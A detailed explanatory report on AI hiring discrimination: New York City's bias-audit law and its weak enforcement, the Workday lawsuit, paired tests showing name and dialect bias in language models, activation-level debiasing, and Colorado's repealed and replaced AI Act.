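No one can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit may not use a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rule, or may be ignoring the rule. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

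Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. Employers have a reason to keep bad results private, because a rejected applicant could use them in court. A discrimination suit could cost far more than the penalty for not publishing, which the researchers calculated to be at most $547,500 a year.

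Selective publication probably isn't the whole explanation. The pymetrics data show that pooled ratios can look acceptable even if nobody withholds results. An outsider who sees only the published averages can't distinguish selective publication from the effect of pooling.

The notices and audits were of little use to job seekers. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who asks for a human reviewer instead has even less information, since no law requires employers to disclose how biased those reviewers are.

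### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

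DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. Nobody has fully investigated these possible violations, but the gap is too large for differences in judgement alone to explain. DCWP hadn't followed its own review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

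DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first argument is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and receives few will see little evidence of non-compliance even if it is widespread. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

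The agency has since gained a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. It isn't yet clear whether any of this will lead to more or better audits.

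### Suing the vendor

Local Law 144 puts the whole duty on employers, although vendors build the tools and usually hold the data. A federal case in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, may decide whether a vendor can be liable under discrimination law. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that companies using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs have since proposed classes that also include sex.

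Workday isn't the employer, so Mobley needed another legal basis for suing it. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruits candidates. It accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, who may plausibly have delegated to it the task of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The EEOC had supported this theory. The ruling allows the claim to proceed but doesn't establish that Workday acted as an agent or that its tools discriminate.

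In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim against Workday as a group. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, a position that two appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Claims under California law are also going ahead.

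More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the other proposed classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

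The evidence from pymetrics could help either the plaintiffs or Workday. It helps the plaintiffs by showing that a good average doesn't prove a vendor's tool is free of adverse impact. But about nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, so a result for one position is weak evidence about another. That supports Workday's objection to treating applicants for thousands of different jobs as one group. New York's audits won't help with the age claim, since they don't cover age.

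Sarah Bana, one of the leaders of the pymetrics study, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that the hiring firm is legally exposed. Employers would be unwise to assume that the case moves this risk to vendors.

### Whether publishing is worth it

Lawyers who represent employers objected to Local Law 144 from the start. Freedberg, Ray and Paretti predicted in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that it would make a broad range of hiring software "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. The employer that kept its tools away from New York jobs is one example. For most employers, though, the prediction looks wrong, because the rule lets them decide that their tools aren't covered.

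Supporters argue that employers should have to account publicly for how their tools treat real applicants, which Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes as the law's purpose. Compliance has been poor, but the best argument for publication is that the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems only because 32 companies had posted their audits. The pymetrics study, by contrast, depended on a vendor that agreed to share its data, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

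They recommend that auditors report adverse impact for each position. This would be the most useful change to the audits, and an auditor who already holds pooled records could often make it easily. It would also produce more ratios below 0.8, giving employers another reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. The city would therefore also have to limit employers' discretion to decide whether they are covered, for instance by requiring an audit whenever a tool's score can remove someone from consideration, however much weight the employer says it gives the score.

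## Language models that infer group membership from text

New York's auditors can compare selection rates whatever software an employer uses. Explaining a gap in those rates is harder when the software is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing. A lender can list its model's inputs and measure the proxy capacity of each one. A résumé doesn't come with such a list, and the model reads the applicant's name, address, college, hobbies and grammar together, all of which can carry information about race or sex.

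Deleting the name from a résumé doesn't stop a language model from inferring the applicant's group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated there with particular groups. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash guess each applicant's ethnicity and sex, and graded the guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.97 for ethnicity, and the languages alone were enough. Languages revealed nothing about sex, but the score for sex rose from 0.47 to 0.77 when activities were added, to 0.86 with volunteering as well, and to 0.98 with hobbies too.

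A model that can infer an applicant's group might not use that inference in its decision. Testers check this by changing the text that signals the group and seeing whether the decision changes.

### Paired testing

Economists developed this method to study human employers, by sending out applications that were identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted it for 14 language models:

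1. Take a real job posting and write an applicant profile for it.
2. Make two copies that differ only in the signal, here a distinctively Black or distinctively white name.
3. Give each copy to the model separately, with the same instructions, and record whether it recommends an interview.
4. Repeat this with many postings and names. If the model's answers vary from run to run, repeat each request too.
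5. Count the pairs in which only one copy succeeded, and test whether they split evenly between the groups.

Pairs in which both copies get the same answer carry no information about the gap. Write *b* for the number of pairs in which only the first group's copy succeeded and *c* for the number in which only the second group's did. McNemar's test then calculates:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

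With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the white name alone succeeded in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black name alone in 443. The gap is 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. The χ² value is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Few testers have that many pairs. Suppose a model interviews only the applicant from group A in 4% of pairs and only the one from group B in 2%:

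| Pairs tested | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Gap | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 4 | 2 points | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2 points | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 2 points | 66 |

A tester with 200 pairs would find no significant difference, although the gap is the same in every row. Detecting the gap with 80% probability takes about 1,200 pairs. If the model's answers differed within pairs just as often but the gap were only half a point, it would take about 19,000.

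*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports that three models assigned jobs in much the same way whether a sentence was in standard or African American English, but the test used only 15 pairs of sentences. For a difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, at least six decisions would have had to change with the dialect, all in the same direction. Running each pair a hundred times would only have measured more precisely how the models treat those 15 pairs.

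Some models also change their answers after almost any edit. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models used to rank applicants can be about as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics as to demographic edits. This instability should flip decisions about equally in both directions, so it is unlikely to look like bias in McNemar's test. But it could easily look like bias in a study that only counts how often decisions change, so such a study needs control pairs that differ by an irrelevant edit.

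### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known paired test of language models used dialect as the signal. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", which became "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to different next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

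"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five language models, the newest being GPT-4. The models linked speakers of African American English less with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist, and more with jobs such as cook or guard. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already convicted of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

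These figures are evidence that dialect influences the models, but they don't estimate its effect on real verdicts, because courts don't decide cases on a tweet. The matched translations rule out differences in meaning as the cause. Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't adequately explain the results. They got similar results from unmatched tweets, which are less controlled but closer to real life, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

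When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the models described them much more favorably. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* lists the five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African Americans as passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For speakers of the dialect, they were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made the open stereotypes more favorable but had no clear effect on the hidden ones. That finding comes from comparing only two models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

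Newer models still rate people lower for their dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 15 short self-introductions written in both dialects. On average, the models called the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. The gap appeared in all 19 models and was significant in 14.

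Törnberg also put Black and white names into otherwise identical biographies. This time all 19 models rated the people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average. An auditor who only swapped names would have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for but not the rest. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine how developers trained the models.

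The size of the dialect effect is less certain than its direction. Törnberg wrote the 15 texts by applying a list of grammatical features, and few people would use so many of them in a job application. An employer could also defend marking down informal writing for a job that involves writing to customers, but could hardly defend it for a warehouse job.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 real tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and had three models rate them for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when they rated both versions together. This matters for hiring because recruiters often want software to rank applicants against each other. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues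 had found more favourable answers when their prompts explicitly mentioned race. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since rating a labelled tweet is a different task from describing African Americans in general.

### Résumé experiments since 2025

Tests that signal race by name now mostly find no gap or one that favours Black applicants. Gao and colleagues' results include models released in 2026:

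| Model | Interview rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | −0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, ten of the other 12 models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for this is limited because they tested only one model released before 2024. The evidence that newer models don't favour white names in this test is strong.

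*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found larger effects in the same direction across 29 models and 177 occupations. When candidates were otherwise identical, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The profiles given to the models stated each candidate's group, so the 2026 experiment tested how models treat a known characteristic, not whether they infer it.

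All of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule of thumb. If a model selects women 13% more often than men, men's selection rate is 0.88 of women's, which is above the 0.8 threshold. A New York bias audit wouldn't cover the disability penalty.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effects to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They compared ten models before and after this stage. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty grew to two and a half times its earlier size. But before post-training the models barely responded to anything in the profiles, and the weight they gave to qualifications also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier size. Much of the increase in the group effects may therefore come from models starting to use the profile at all.

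Other studies also found a bias in favour of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all favoured women.

A tester who looks only at interview decisions will miss gender gaps in recommended pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five older models estimate a salary for each version. Every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average.

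Tan and colleagues' results from Singapore differ again. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2. Chinese men's résumés ranked highest most often, while those of Indian and Malay women tended to rank lowest. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. A model that passes a test with American names can evidently fail one that uses another country's groups and signals.

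### What happens when the test becomes more realistic

Whether a model passes a test can also depend on details of the prompt that are unrelated to the applicant. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and told them not to discriminate. In a simple test, this instruction kept the racial gap close to zero. The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

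Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from Meta's description, since such phrases might have explained the direction of the gap. The gap stayed about the same. It disappeared when they asked the models to reason before answering, then returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the largest gaps were about 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

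A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a product behaves. A vendor's software may use different instructions, send the model only part of the résumé, or rank applicants instead of answering yes or no. Even Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description. The employer or vendor should run the pairs through the actual product, with its own job adverts and cut-offs, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

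Asking a model to explain its decisions is a poor substitute for testing them. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation made the average gap slightly larger, although the effect varied between models and wasn't statistically significant.

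*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure. One language model reads a few dozen applications and suggests characteristics that might affect the decision. For each characteristic, the program creates pairs of applications that differ in it and applies McNemar's test to the decisions, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. It flags a characteristic that passes if the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the decisions that changed. On 1,336 résumés, the program found unmentioned advantages of about 3 to 5 points for women and Black applicants in several of seven models. It also found that one model favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, though nobody had specified that characteristic in advance.

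The method is useful because testers don't have to guess every proxy in advance. But its individual findings need checking, because about a third of the biases it flagged across hiring, lending and admissions had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. In many other cases, race or sex did appear in the models' reasoning, so that reasoning sometimes reveals the use of these attributes, but not reliably.

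### What a name or a hobby signals

Paired tests show that an edit changed the decision, but the edit may signal more than group membership. Keita and colleagues note that a name also signals education, income and citizenship, so a model that treats Emily and Lakisha differently might be responding to class. Using many names for each group keeps one unusual name from skewing the result, but it doesn't help if the names common in one group also suggest lower incomes.

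If a model gives lower scores to applicants with names common among Black people because it associates those names with social class rather than race, a claim of disparate treatment by race would be weaker, but the disparate impact would be the same.

A college named on a résumé can signal both race and prestige. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Suppressing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap, which is good evidence that more than prestige was involved. The evidence would be more convincing if the researchers hadn't derived that representation from names, which may also signal class.

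The edits can also be unnatural. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so their figures measure how models respond to obvious clues, not how often real applicants are disadvantaged. Some hobbies may also be relevant to the job, and an employer could reasonably value a robotics club. To check for this, the researchers changed only the languages on the résumé, for jobs that required no specific language. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested.

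Keita and colleagues' measurement of the salary gap had a similar flaw, because the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they changed only the name, title and pronouns between versions. These changes still raised salary estimates for men in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it was between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

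### Removing race from inside the model

Telling a model to be fair can increase its bias. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, added a sentence against discrimination to a hiring prompt for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and their measure of racial bias more than doubled. A differently worded instruction made the model reject every applicant, which treats groups equally but makes the model useless for hiring.

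Researchers have therefore tried to change how the model represents race internally. As it reads, a language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks gave models texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages points in a "race direction". They found a direction for sex in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, the intervention moves every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

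*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Here *v* is the activation, *u* is the race direction (with length 1), *v*·*u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 1 and 3, *m* is 2. An applicant at 2.8 and another at 0.9 both move to 2, and the rest of each activation stays the same.

This reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them, including those where the college was the only clue to race. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

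Nguyen and Tan had less success with two small models. They searched for the part of the activation that encodes race by copying it from one applicant to another and checking whether the decision changed as if they had swapped the names. Averaging that part across applicants cut Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but the fix could fail when they changed the prompt format. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and intervened at every layer and every word, which may be why their method held up better.

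A model can contain information about race that a search of its internals misses. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a model making mortgage decisions and showed, by shifting its activations, that information about race could affect those decisions. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, found no feature for race in the same model, possibly because the information was spread across many features.

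Dialect bias may need its own remedies. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all tended to continue African American English in standard English, and that shifting their activations reduced this more than prompts or further training did. This fault is milder than rating the writer as less hireable. Kondapally and colleagues addressed biased ratings by training a model to give the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap on some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared two.

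All of these repairs require access to the model's internals. An employer that uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't make them, so it would have to rely on the developer to make them and use paired tests to check the result.

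## Colorado's repealed duty to assess algorithmic discrimination

In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law than New York City's audit law, which covers only hiring and promotion and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. Colorado's law would have required companies in many industries to look for discrimination in their AI systems, try to prevent it, and record what they found. The legislature voted in 2026 to replace those duties, before the state had enforced any of them.

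### What the 2024 act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, covered AI that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or was a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions concerned education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. Giving a score no more weight than an interview would not have exempted an employer from the act, although it can exempt one from the rules in New York.

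Developers, the companies that built AI systems, and deployers, the companies that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected attribute. The word "unlawful" seems to tie the definition to existing discrimination law, so a gap in outcomes between groups would not have counted if that law accepted the company's justification. On this reading, the act mainly added a duty to look for discrimination that was already illegal.

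Deployers had to run a risk management programme, which had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework such as the one from the US standards agency, NIST. They also had to complete an impact assessment for each system or group of comparable systems. It had to cover:

1. the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
2. any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them
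3. the categories of data the system uses and the outputs it produces
4. the categories of data the deployer used to customise it, if any
5. the metrics used to evaluate its performance and known limitations
6. any measures to tell people about the system
7. monitoring and safeguards after deployment

The deployer had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It also had to review every system annually to ensure that the system wasn't causing algorithmic discrimination. If it discovered that a system had caused such discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

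None of the seven items specified a measure of fairness or a threshold, and the deployer had to include only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. The postcode lender, which has no record of its applicants' groups, might have written that it knew of no risk, but that would have been a poor answer because anyone in lending can foresee that a postcode carries information about race. The annual review was probably the stronger requirement, because a company could hardly ensure that a system wasn't discriminating without comparing groups.

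The public would not have seen the assessments. The attorney general could demand them, but the act exempted them from the state's open records law. It also required deployers to publish a statement describing the types of high-risk system they used, how they managed the risks, and, in detail, the information they collected and used. It did not require them to publish test results, whereas New York's employers must publish their impact ratios.

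The act also had large exemptions. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance law counted as compliant, although the state still has no official test under that law. Banks counted as compliant if regulators examined them under equivalent AI rules. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees still owed people reasonable care, but it could skip the programme, the assessments and the annual review if it met several conditions, including not training the system on its own data.

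### Delays and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. The duties were to start on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers tried to amend the act in 2025 but could agree only to delay it until 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

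On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. The company also argued that the state was forcing it to redesign its systems to match the state's views, and that the act was too vague, burdened commerce between states and denied people equal protection.

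The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

Some of these arguments fit the act's text better than others. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* lists three terms that xAI called inadequately defined: "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". The act defined the first two at length but not the third. The diversity exemption was also narrower than xAI suggested, because it covered using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, not to choose among them by race. But the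 exemption did favour one purpose over others, which gave xAI a more specific provision to challenge than the general duty of care. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

Senators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, both chambers passed it by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Polis had wanted changes for two years.

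### What replaced the duty

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives people rights when an automated system contributes to a decision against them, but removes the requirement that companies look for discrimination.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Output assists in a decision and could alter it | Output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
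| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, and how it tested for discrimination | Uses, training data, limitations and known risks |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, with the types and sources of data | The system's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
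| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |

Suppose the postcode lender refuses an applicant from group B. Under the new act, the applicant can learn that the lender used their postcode, correct it if it is wrong, and ask for a human review. But the postcode is probably right, and a reviewer looking at one application can't see how often the lender approves each group. These rights can help someone whose data are wrong or whose case the model handled badly, but they will not reveal a gap in approval rates between groups. At most, the explanations might give a lawyer or journalist a reason to investigate.

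One improvement in the new act is that it defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, have authority to override the decision, and not simply default to the system's output. Experience in Amsterdam and New York suggests that the definition of human involvement matters a great deal in practice.

It also makes clear that developers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. A court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, marketed or configured it. Contracts generally cannot shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs have had to argue that a software vendor is its customers' agent. Claimants in Colorado should find it easier to hold a developer liable, though they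 would still have to prove discrimination.

The act still has large exemptions. Most of it doesn't apply to hospitals and other health organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they hire people. A Colorado hospital that used a risk score like the one that predicted cost instead of need would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the loss of "important safety and testing requirements". The criticism is fair on proxy discrimination, because the new act preserves people's right to sue over discrimination but takes away the records that might have helped them prove it.

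### A start date without enforcement

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, published on 11 August 2026, offered two standards for deciding when a system "materially influences" a decision. Both presume material influence in certain circumstances, but let a company rebut the presumption by showing that a person exercised independent judgement. The second standard would probably make it easier for companies to place today's tools outside the act, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. If so, Colorado could repeat New York's problem of employers deciding that the law doesn't cover them.

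The attorney general released a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, and argued that companies should get at least 12 months to comply once the rules are final. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer is not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

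The xAI case may give companies a delay anyway. In a *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) of 27 April, a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement that stops the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. The agreement covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and it isn't limited to violations by xAI. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request. If the attorney general adopted them on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January to file, and the ruling would come later.

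The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists no such request as of mid-November. EPIC notes that the new act may make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removes many of the disputed provisions. The case is still open, and probably no one will be able to enforce the new duties when they begin.

The order also covers the six months between 30 June 2026, when the old act's duties were due to start, and 1 January 2027, when its repeal takes effect. Read literally, the old act applied during those months, but only the attorney general could have enforced it, and the order prevented that. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the old act "never implemented", which is accurate in practice.

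Even after the case ends, enforcement may be modest. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new act's first budget year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated.

### What agencies enforce and what the law allows

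Colorado repealed its duty while the federal government was abandoning disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and set a goal of eliminating the liability as far as possible. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending regulation, and the Federal Trade Commission, which also polices lenders, changed its policy in the same direction. The health department did the same for its Title VI rules.

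None of this repeals a statute, as 14 state attorneys general argued in September 2026 in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact claims remain valid and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Colorado's attorney general was not one of the 14. The guidance shows what these officials are prepared to enforce, but it creates no new rights and doesn't bind the courts.

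The effect of the federal retreat varies by field. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment discrimination law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue even if the federal employment agency won't help them. Justice Department lawyers have challenged the constitutionality of the agency's guidelines, but only a court can strike down the statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims.

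The law on lending is less certain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims. For decades lenders relied on the regulation, which the bureau has changed. Opponents sued over the new rule in October 2026. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could find that the Act still allows these claims or that the old regulation was never valid.

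People have the least protection in federally funded programmes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under Title VI's disparate impact regulations, so enforcement depended on agencies. When an agency stops enforcing them, a patient or student may have no federal claim based on effects alone, unless another statute provides one.

### Does liability for outcomes lead to quotas?

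Opponents argue that a company can't know in advance whether a court will accept its reasons for a disparity, so its safest course is to eliminate the disparity, even if this means treating individuals differently by race. In the xAI case, the Justice Department predicted that under Colorado's 2024 act "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in its 2015 housing decision, warning that liability based on a statistical disparity alone could push defendants towards quotas. It required claimants to show that a particular policy caused the disparity.

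A clear example of such pressure is New Haven's decision to throw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, partly for fear of a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

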